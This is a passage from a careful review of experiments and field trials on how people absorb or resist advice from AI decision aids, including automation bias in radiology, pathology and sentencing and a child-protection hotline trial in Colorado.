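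Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias, answering "sad" 49.9 percent of the time. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 32.72 percent of the time.

The more important measure was the first answer participants gave, before they saw the network's. The share of "sad" first answers rose from 50.72 percent in the first of six blocks to 61.44 percent in the last. The average over all six blocks was 56.3 percent, 0.84 standard deviations above the level before participants interacted with the network. By the usual conventions in psychology, this is a large effect.

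Participants' own judgement had shifted, because they could not have copied an answer they had not yet seen. Douglas County's teams also decide before they see the score, but the face experiment suggests that scores on earlier reports can still influence how they first judge a new report.

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they tested only one cycle of the feedback loop. They did not train a second network on the new group's answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off.

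### People in place of the network

Glickman and Sharot then replaced the network with another 50 participants to test whether people pass on bias in the same way. They studied the first group's answers to 100 sets and then judged ten new ones alone. They answered "sad" 54.8 percent of the time, which was not reliably different from the first group's rate. When another 50 people worked with these human answers for 300 trials, their own initial answers did not drift.

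This comparison alone cannot show that people resist human influence better than AI influence, because the human answers were also much less biased than the network's. The researchers therefore ran two more groups, one that saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and one that saw human answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "Sad" first answers, first block to last |
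|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No reliable change |

When participants disagreed with a source labelled as an AI, they changed their answers about a third of the time, regardless of who or what had produced the source's answers. How much their own judgement drifted depended on both the label and the content, and it drifted most when the source was strongly biased and labelled as an AI.

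Across the four groups, how often people gave way to the AI did not change detectably over the six blocks, even though first answers drifted in three of the groups. A manager who tracked only how often caseworkers changed their minds after seeing a score could miss this drift.

### Accurate aids also change judgement

In their second experiment, Glickman and Sharot used a task with no initial bias. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of 100 moving dots went from left to right. After 30 trials alone, participants worked for 30 trials with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and one was wrong by about as much but in no consistent direction. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer.

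With the biased algorithm, participants' estimates went from 0.62 to 2.66 points too high. This effect was small (0.28 standard deviations): participants absorbed only about 2 points of the algorithm's 25-point bias. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.03 to 13.48 points. The inconsistent algorithm made no reliable difference to either measure, so participants learned from a pattern in the advice and not from mere exposure to it.

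Longer use strengthened both effects. In follow-up experiments, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks and developed a bias of about 5 points, which grew by roughly 1 point per block. Another 50 used only the accurate algorithm and reduced their error by 3.55 points. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) mentions a study of disease screening, then under review, in which unbiased advice also improved users' judgement.

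Participants in the main dot experiment also rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated the accurate one about a point higher than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two algorithms actually had equal influence, and conclude that people were unaware of how strongly the biased one had affected them. The claim of equal influence is less secure than the ratings because it compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy, which have no natural common scale. One of the two methods used to calculate influence also divides by a starting bias that was close to zero on average.

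The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 percent showed white men. They showed these pictures to 50 people, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and showed abstract patterns to a control group of another 50. Before and after viewing the images, participants chose which of six people of different race and gender was most likely to be a financial manager. The first group chose the white man 32.36 percent of the time before and 38.20 percent afterwards, while the control group's choices barely changed. The participants saw only examples and received no advice, which suggests that a caseworker might absorb a pattern from a stream of scores without deciding to rely on them.

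### After the aid is withdrawn

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) measured people's judgement after they lost the aid, whereas the dot and face experiments measured it while people were still using one. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. They followed a simple rule, such as counting a sample as positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. The aid was right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on the other ten, which had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light.

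In the second of three experiments, people with the aid misclassified 35 percent of these ten samples, compared with 6 percent for people without it. After losing the aid, the first group still misclassified 18 percent of such samples, compared with 5 percent for people who had never had it. This 13-point gap is a skill effect as defined earlier. It appeared only on the kind of sample the aid had misclassified, and both groups made almost no errors on the rest.

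The error also spread to new cases. Vicente and Matute added five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule did not determine how to classify them. Former users of the aid classified on average 2.91 of the five in the direction of its earlier errors, compared with 2.15 for the others.

In the third experiment, practicing without the aid first did not protect participants from its errors. Those who did so misclassified 7 percent of the critical samples while working alone, but 37 percent once they had the aid. Those who started with the aid misclassified 37 percent with it and 33 percent after losing it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About 81 percent of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice, so noticing an aid's mistakes is evidently not enough to stop people from adopting them.

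Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have stopped examining the samples closely and needed time to start again, or may have learned a new and wrong rule from the aid. The lack of a clear fall in the third experiment favours the second explanation. However, the unaided phase directly followed the aided one, so their claim of a long-term influence goes beyond the evidence.

The same researchers repeated the test with 243 people in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. After losing the aid, unwarned users misclassified 24 percent of the critical samples, compared with 6 percent for people who had never used it. A third group, who were warned at the start that AI can be biased and make mistakes, misclassified 15 percent. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made the error less persistent, because this group did not differ reliably from the people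 who had never had the aid. But the warned group did not differ reliably from the unwarned users either, so the benefit remains uncertain. The warning made almost no difference while people were using the aid, when the two groups' error rates were 32 and 35 percent.

In another of the 2026 experiments, students who received no information about the aid's accuracy guessed that 22.3 percent of its advice was wrong, when the true figure was 16.7 percent. Their guess was closer than those of students who had been given an error or accuracy rate, but the students without this information made the most errors on the critical samples. They could estimate roughly how often the aid failed without knowing which samples to check.

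### Advice that fits a stereotype

People's existing beliefs may also affect whether they absorb a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people in four experiments to choose character traits for strangers based on photographs of their faces. Earlier volunteers had rated how strongly they associated each trait with men or with women. Participants first judged 24 faces alone, then another 24 with recommendations they believed came from an AI.

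Without advice, people chose more "male" traits for men and more "female" traits for women. Stereotypical advice widened this gap, and advice that contradicted the stereotype reversed it. In the second experiment, the gap in people's choices was 46 percent as large as the gap in the stereotypical advice, but only 29 percent as large as the gap in the contrary advice. Allan and colleagues take this as evidence that stereotypical influence spreads more easily.

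The gap between these figures exaggerates selective adherence because people started with a stereotypical bias, which adds to the first figure and subtracts from the second. The figures would have differed even if both kinds of advice had moved people by the same amount. The researchers also counted how often people chose the recommended traits. The kind of advice hardly affected this for women's faces, but people followed contrary advice less often for men's faces. Any selective adherence was therefore limited to judgements of men.

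In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the bare recommendations with short descriptions written by GPT-3.5, an older language model, and the difference between the two kinds of advice was no longer reliable. Neutral descriptions removed participants' initial bias altogether. In the fourth experiment, where GPT-3.5 could word the descriptions more freely, neutral descriptions did not remove the bias. The advice stayed on the screen throughout, so the results do not show what people would have chosen after it was taken away.

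*Disparate Interactions* (2019), a well-known early experiment by the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen, used a task closer to casework. Lay people online predicted the risk posed by criminal defendants, with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race, which raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. The study showed that a score's effect on fairness depends on how people use it, but did not measure how that use changes with experience.

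### Early errors and later trust

When an aid's errors appear can affect how much people rely on it. In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute kept the misleading samples out of the first ten trials because an early failure might have led users to lose trust in the aid. They cite studies by other teams in which people who saw an AI fail at the start were less inclined to follow it afterwards. Such people may also reject good advice, which would be a case of algorithm aversion.

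The high error rates in the tissue experiments are therefore partly due to the aid giving correct advice at first. In the 2026 experiment on accuracy information, students who had no such information followed the wrong advice more often in the second half of the critical samples than in the first. This resembles the growing automation bias in Wang and Baiocchi's model. If the errors had come first, the same aid might have produced something closer to alert fatigue. Two agencies could buy identical software and develop different habits because one happened to see an obvious error in its first week.

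### From short tasks to casework

Participants in these experiments had little reason to worry about a mistake. Glickman and Sharot paid a bonus of at most £2 for good performance in the face and dot tasks, and no child's safety depended on the answers. Higher stakes might make caseworkers check an aid more carefully, or might equally make them follow it more if they expect blame for going against it, as McLaughlin and Spiess argue. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

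The participants also saw the 12 faces for only half a second, which gave them good reason to learn from a program whose answers seemed more certain. A screening team has much more information about each case, which should weaken the drift in casework. That is uncertain, though, because participants in the tissue task had everything they needed in the picture and still adopted the error.

The experiment and casework also differ in pace. In the face experiment, people received 300 pieces of advice in quick succession. At twelve minutes per report, a Douglas County team would need 60 hours of reviews, spread among other work, to see as many scores. Caseworkers therefore have more time to forget a pattern, but they may also use the tool for years. Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish how long the effect lasts.

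Researchers gave the dot algorithm and the tissue aid large biases to make the effect measurable. The dot algorithm was wrong by 25 points on average, and the tissue aid failed on every sample of one kind. People might pick up less bias from a deployed aid with a subtler flaw. The face network is more realistic in this respect because its bias came from ordinary human answers.

An agency could look for the same drift in its own work. If Douglas County recorded each team's preliminary decision, analysts could check whether those decisions moved closer to the scores over time. But the dot experiments show that people also move towards an accurate aid, so analysts would need some independently verified cases to tell whether the teams were learning from the scores or adopting their bias.

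## Experiments on automation and confirmation effects in professionals

Training and experience, which most participants in the laboratory studies lacked, might help professionals notice when an aid is wrong. Researchers have tested this by controlling whether an aid's advice was correct or agreed with what the professional already thought. More than half of the randomised trials of decision aids that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed were in medicine (149 of 274). One reason may be that a biopsy or a later scan can often show who was right, whereas officials and judges usually decide cases with no agreed answer.

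### Officials and judges

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc simulated decisions about teachers' employment. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

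The second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow advice that predicted low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice. In a third experiment, with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more alert.

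The finding on automation bias shows only that an algorithm had no more influence than an expert. Participants may still have followed an algorithm whose advice they would have rejected on the other evidence alone. Glickman and Sharot did find that people gave way more often to a source labelled as an AI than to another ordinary participant, but they did not compare the AI with an expert.

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a defendant convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file contained a risk assessment. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *The role of risk assessment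 instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, gives the probability that a judge would choose jail or prison.

| Defendant | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

The risk assessment reversed which defendant the judges treated more harshly, but the average for the two defendants is about 53 percent in both columns. A court that tracked only its overall incarceration rate would miss the change.

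Skeem and colleagues think that poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. A risk assessment may direct the judge's attention to the likelihood of another crime. The judges may then have found the same risk information more alarming for a labourer who had dropped out of high school than for a computer technician with a degree. That would resemble selective adherence, although the judges were interpreting risk information, not accepting or rejecting a proposed sentence. The explanation is plausible, but the sentences the judges chose are not enough to confirm it.

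Every judge in the experiment had sentencing experience, so experience did not prevent the reversal. But the researchers deliberately wrote a case in which either probation or incarceration was reasonable, which left the most room for irrelevant facts to matter. Studies of real pretrial and sentencing decisions mostly find that risk scores have little effect on them.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

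Researchers can score radiologists' answers as right or wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a rating on a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

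| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This group had only five readers, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal.

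The gap between the last two columns combines the help readers got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The published comparison includes no unaided readings, so the two effects can't be separated. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60 percent of the mammograms correctly alone, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated.

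In a pilot study published in July 2026, Yan Chen and colleagues tested how a commercial AI tool affected ten mammography readers. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the readers interpreted cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool, which marked suspicious areas and scored each one. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the tool. This is close to automation bias as defined earlier, since the readers had caught many of these cancers on their own.

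The tool also raised false alarms in 14 cases without cancer, but readers correctly cleared 39 percent of these cases with the tool, compared with 21 percent without it. The low scores on some marks may have reassured them. In one normal mammogram, the tool marked three areas but scored none above 35 percent, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something suspicious fell from six without the tool to two with it.

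Both changes could also have occurred because readers had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious by the second round, since the unaided round always came first. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Chen and colleagues' eye-tracking data give some support to automation bias. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. But these differences seem too small to explain a fall of 32 points. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

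Experience protected readers much more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in 20 scans, with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 percent. The share fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3 percent among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

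These results may differ because experts can resist an aid's false alarms more easily than they can catch its misses. A false alarm points to a particular spot, and someone who has seen many arteries may recognise a harmless variation there. When an aid misses something, the expert has to find it without a prompt. The mammography results partly fit this explanation, because Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow suggestions that put the category too high. An experienced hotline caseworker might therefore be good at dismissing a mistaken score of 18 but no better than a new colleague at noticing what a mistaken score of 2 had missed.

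Professional experience is also different from experience with an AI aid. Readers who had more than 15 years' experience in 2023 had learned much of their job before AI suggestions were common. People who train with an aid from the start may not develop the same ability to reject its errors. In an editorial on Chen and colleagues' study, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing trainees and young radiologists.

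### When wrong advice overturns a right answer

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 people, including pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Participants first did this alone, to record their own judgement of each image before they saw any advice. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on some others. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

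One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, participants moved their answer across the threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, noting that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right and cases where the participant had been wrong from the start. The rate would be higher if it included only cases in which a wrong AI could have overturned a right answer. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Tumour cell estimates are known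 to be highly variable, and a participant might have given a different answer two weeks later anyway. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

The AI did reduce the average error, from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it. An aid can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still turn more right decisions into wrong ones than wrong decisions into right ones. With a decision threshold of 25 percent, moving an estimate from 60 to 45 when the truth is 40 removes most of the error but doesn't change the decision. Moving an estimate from 27 to 23 when the truth is 26 adds only two points of error but makes the decision wrong. Agencies that apply thresholds to scores need to check decisions as well as average accuracy.

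These reversals were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 cases each. When participants switched to a wrong answer, their estimates were off by an average of 27.79 points with the countdown and 19.42 without it. The researchers did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. They also note that pathologists in practice face a large volume of samples rather than a countdown for each one.

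Participants also relied more on the AI under time pressure. Psychologists often measure reliance by the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 20, receives advice of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related measure, which divides the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance between the final answer and the advice. This measure rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

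This measure does not account for the direction of a change. A person who moved from 20 to 10 after receiving advice of 40 would score 0.25 despite moving away from the advice. Someone who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different estimate after two weeks would also score above zero. The figures of 0.49 and 0.55 therefore include some ordinary variation.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment further in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own first estimate. They describe this as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to early information. But they note that it is generally rational to give well-intentioned, independent advice about half the weight, and that people typically give it only about 30 percent. A weight near one half is therefore weak evidence of a bias.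 Relying more on the AI under time pressure could be sensible too, since participants' own estimates got worse when they had to hurry while the AI's stayed the same. That reliance does harm when the AI is wrong, as the larger errors in the 19 rushed reversals suggest.

Participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who felt more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident during the aided round relied on it more. These are correlations, and relying less on the AI helps only if people reject wrong advice more than right advice. Experiments outside pathology have found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on an aid when they had to hurry and another in which they relied on it less.

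### Explanations and language models

Professionals might spot an aid's mistakes more easily if it showed how it reached its output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. They randomly assigned the clinicians to see AI predictions with or without explanations (PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). Several hundred took part between April 2022 and January 2023 (AuntMinnie, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*).

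The clinicians read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included test results and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, they diagnosed the first two cases alone, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. Their accuracy on the first two was 73 percent. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

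The standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62 percent. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that explanations did not reverse this loss. At those rates, the loss would cancel the gain if the biased model supplied about 28 percent of the predictions.

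The experiment used image-based explanations, which can show what part of an X-ray influenced a model. But a model can base its diagnosis on the right part of a lung and still be wrong. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against image-based explanations than against explanations in general. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that researchers still had much to do to explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand.

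Explanations also added little when the advice was mostly helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was small enough to be due to chance.

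Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which could make their errors more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible, but none of the studies it reviewed had tested it directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) has a suitable design for testing how doctors respond to such errors, because it gave radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) wrong interpretations of breast images with numerical risk estimates. But it counted any answer that matched the wrong suggestion as automation bias, so its rate will be too high unless researchers subtract the errors that residents make without the AI.

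### When the aid and the professional agree

Most of these experiments study aids that lead people away from a right answer. *‘Just like I thought’* tested how Dutch police officers responded to a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Explanations did not affect their trust.

Officers' greater trust in recommendations that matched their own plans is better evidence of a confirmation effect than the fact that they followed those recommendations. An officer who never looked at the screen would still appear to follow every recommendation that matched his plan. The greater trust may also be partly reasonable, because someone who is usually right has reason to trust an adviser more when they agree.

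The table separates this effect from automation bias, for a decision with two possible answers. The counts come from the pathology experiment.

| | Aid agrees with the professional's first view | Aid disagrees with the professional's first view |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Both are right. Agreement may raise confidence, but the decision is sound. | The professional is wrong. Following the aid corrects the error (29 cases). Rejecting it may be algorithm aversion. |
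| **Aid is wrong** | Both are wrong. A confirmation effect makes the shared error harder to notice. | The professional is right. Following the aid is automation bias (38 cases). Rejecting it avoids the error. |

*‘Just like I thought’* concludes that officers who follow only the advice that suits them will avoid automation bias, and that their discretion can stop faulty recommendations. It also concludes that these officers will reject advice that would have corrected them, which limits how far a fair system could correct human bias.

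Shared errors are the hardest to study because nobody changes their answer, so researchers have to measure something else, such as confidence or whether people keep looking for evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave reasons for the changes they made after seeing AI output. They sometimes said they changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The study describes this as possible "passive reassurance", since the residents may have become surer without examining the image again.

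How much confidence should rise depends on whether the person and the aid make the same mistakes. In an invented example, a caseworker and an aid are each right in 80 of 100 cases, and every case has two possible answers.

| Their errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| Partly shared | 72 | 12 | 16 | 86% |
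| Identical | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

When a caseworker and an aid make unrelated errors, their agreement should make her much more confident. It adds nothing when their errors are identical, because the aid would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong. A caseworker who treats identical errors as unrelated will feel 94 percent sure when she should be 80 percent sure, and may stop looking for evidence too early.

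A person and an aid are more likely to err on the same cases when they use the same information. The Douglas County team's judgment and its score both draw on the family's history, so a wrong entry there can distort both. When team members then see a high score, they may think a second source supports their view, although both rest on the same entry.

Repeated use can make the overlap worse. If professionals' first views drift towards an aid's, as participants' did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, some cases will move from the bottom right of the two-by-two table to the bottom left. In these cases, a caseworker who would once have switched from a right answer to the aid's wrong one will start with the wrong one. A manager who counted only those switches would conclude that automation bias was falling, even if just as many decisions were wrong.

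### What written cases and stored images leave out

In most of these experiments, the professional had little or no information that the aid lacked. In practice, a hotline team has the caller's description, which gives it better reason to depart from the score and a better chance of noticing an error. Judges meet defendants and hear from lawyers, so Skeem and colleagues expect that the effects they found would probably be weaker in a real courtroom. Rosbach and colleagues left out the patients' clinical background and suspect that this made participants less diligent than they would be at work.

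Participants also worked alone. The ninth case in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came with a colleague's opinion, but the colleague was hypothetical and could not answer questions. A real colleague might point out a missed detail. But having a second crew member did not help in Skitka's flight simulator, and colleagues who look at the same output may each assume that another has checked it.

Wrong answers in these experiments harmed no patients or defendants, and no participant faced an inquiry. Like the laboratory studies, the experiments therefore do not show whether higher stakes would make people check an aid more carefully or follow it more often to avoid blame.

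Test cases also contain more problems than ordinary work. Two thirds of the cases in Chen and colleagues' final analysis had cancer, whereas most women who attend screening don't. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the suggestions in their main set wrong, often enough that readers may well have become suspicious. In daily practice, a reader might go for weeks without seeing an obvious error and start to check less. A more accurate aid could therefore produce fewer errors in total but leave people less ready for the ones that remain.

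Finally, the experiments were short. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study read 50 mammograms, and RSNA notes that both inexperienced and experienced readers became faster as they went on. Fifty readings are too few to show whether they were getting used to unfamiliar software or starting to trust the suggestions without checking them.

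## Randomised trials inside agencies and courts

A few trials have randomised whether staff saw an aid's output on real cases. Staff worked under their usual pressures, and researchers could follow what happened to the people in those cases. Three of these trials were in American child protection agencies, one was in a Wisconsin court, and one was in Swiss employment offices.

### Hotline teams in a large Colorado county

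In one of Colorado's largest counties, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool much like Douglas County's. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent predicted chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. Teams of about six people met each weekday morning. Someone read out the caller's account, the supervisor usually looked up the scores, and the team then talked until everyone agreed. The score came before the discussion, whereas Douglas County's teams saw it only after making a preliminary decision.

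From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown to the team or hidden. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, which mattered because the average child appeared in just over two reports. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. When scores were available, teams wrote them in their notes at least 73 percent of the time.

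Teams investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they could see the scores, and seeing them did not lead teams to investigate more high-scoring children. Yet children whose teams could see the scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index of visits that may point to maltreatment, such as emergencies and injuries, was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children.

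These outcomes come from hospital records across the state, so they do not depend on what the agency decided. Grimon and Mills counted visits starting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can lead to a doctor's visit. They also checked whether families had begun to avoid hospitals. Total visits hardly changed, and neither did visits for cancer, which a hotline decision should not affect. When teams looked for a score and the system failed to show one, the children did no better than the control group.

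The 21 percent figure is still uncertain. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068), and the study's 90 percent interval runs from a reduction of about 2 percent to about 40 percent. The trial also had technical problems. A software error overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped, and another 80 children moved from the control group to the group with scores. If the children who changed groups had made no hospital visits of the relevant kinds, the effects on injuries and on the combined index would be smaller and no longer statistically reliable.

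The January 2025 version of the study gave a reduction of 29 percent and differs from the revised version mainly in which children it counted. It measured hospital outcomes only for the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, so that each had at least eight months of later records. The revised version includes all 4,681. The added children probably dilute any real effect, because they had less time to show a benefit and because teams could see scores for the control group too once the trial ended. But the revised version's lower figure is safer to quote, because the trial's registered plan did not mention restricting the sample to the first year, and a choice made later can favour a larger result by accident.

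Grimon and Mills also revised their account of how staff behaved. An early version of their paper reported that teams with the tool became less likely to investigate high-scoring children. They later found that this pattern came from 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings, where staff did not use the tool. The pattern disappeared when those children were excluded, so the early result is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

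### Complementary information

Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams investigated the same number of children with the tool but chose them better. Their main evidence is that the children whom teams did not investigate later scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on the hospital index when the teams had the tool. The agency had not investigated these children's homes, so the difference probably reflects which children the teams left out. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the scores, compared with 6 percent when it had not. The investigators did not routinely see the scores, although they could have found them in the meeting notes.

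Among children who scored 16 or more, teams without the tool tended to investigate those with fewer recent hospital visits. This tendency disappeared when teams had the tool, although they could not see hospital records either way.

The proposed explanation is that the team and the tool each had useful information that the other lacked. The score summarised several hundred items, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, but did not reflect the new report. The team heard what the caller had described and could ask who had custody of the child.

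Suppose two children both score 17. One has that score because of old reports about a half-brother who has since moved out, and the new call is about a custody quarrel. The other has a similar history, but the caller saw fresh bruises. The score doesn't distinguish between these children, but the team can if it has enough attention left for the call after working through the records.

Workers could look up nearly everything that went into the score, so the tool gave them few new facts. It may have helped by summarising that information quickly, which left more of the discussion for the current allegation. The meeting notes offer modest support for this. Teams with the tool mentioned siblings or custody in 63 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent for teams without it, and used words about timing or urgency in 69 percent, compared with 65 percent. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated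 cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

But the discussions did not change much overall. Grimon and Mills trained a program to tell from the topics in the notes whether a team had the tool, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They cannot rule out that seeing any number at all reminded teams to think about family history. A trial that compared the score with a plain reminder could separate these explanations.

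Their mathematical model shows how better judgement can leave the number of investigations unchanged. A team forms an impression of a child's risk, which equals the true risk plus random noise. Because the impression is noisy, the best estimate lies somewhere between it and the average risk of all children:

estimated risk = (1 − *γ*) × average risk + *γ* × impression

*γ* = variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

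As an invented example, suppose the average risk is 10 and both variances are 4. Then *γ* is 0.5, and a team with an impression of 16 should estimate the risk at 13. If the tool reduces the variance of the noise to 1, *γ* rises to 0.8 and the team should estimate 14.8 from the same impression. The variance of the team's errors falls from 2 to 0.8. Some children's estimates go up and others go down, so the team can investigate different children without investigating more of them. However, the model assumes that the tool reduces noise, and it doesn't account for people relying too heavily on a score.

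Grimon and Mills also asked how the tool would have done without the teams. No group in the trial tested this, so they considered a hypothetical rule under which the 30 percent of children with the highest scores would be investigated. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that children who were investigated by teams but would not have been under the rule would have come to no extra harm. Teams with the tool did slightly better than this rule under most plausible assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that people and the tool together beat people alone is therefore stronger than the evidence that they beat the tool alone.

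The findings on race are weaker still, because the sample included only 170 Black children. When teams couldn't see the scores, they investigated Black children with below-median scores about 43 percentage points more often than other children with below-median scores. That gap nearly disappeared when teams could see the scores. Green and Chen found the opposite effect with lay people online, whose responses to risk scores worked against Black defendants. But when Grimon and Mills used the full 1 to 20 score, as they had originally planned, the reduction in the gap was smaller and no longer statistically reliable.

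### Supervisors in Northampton County

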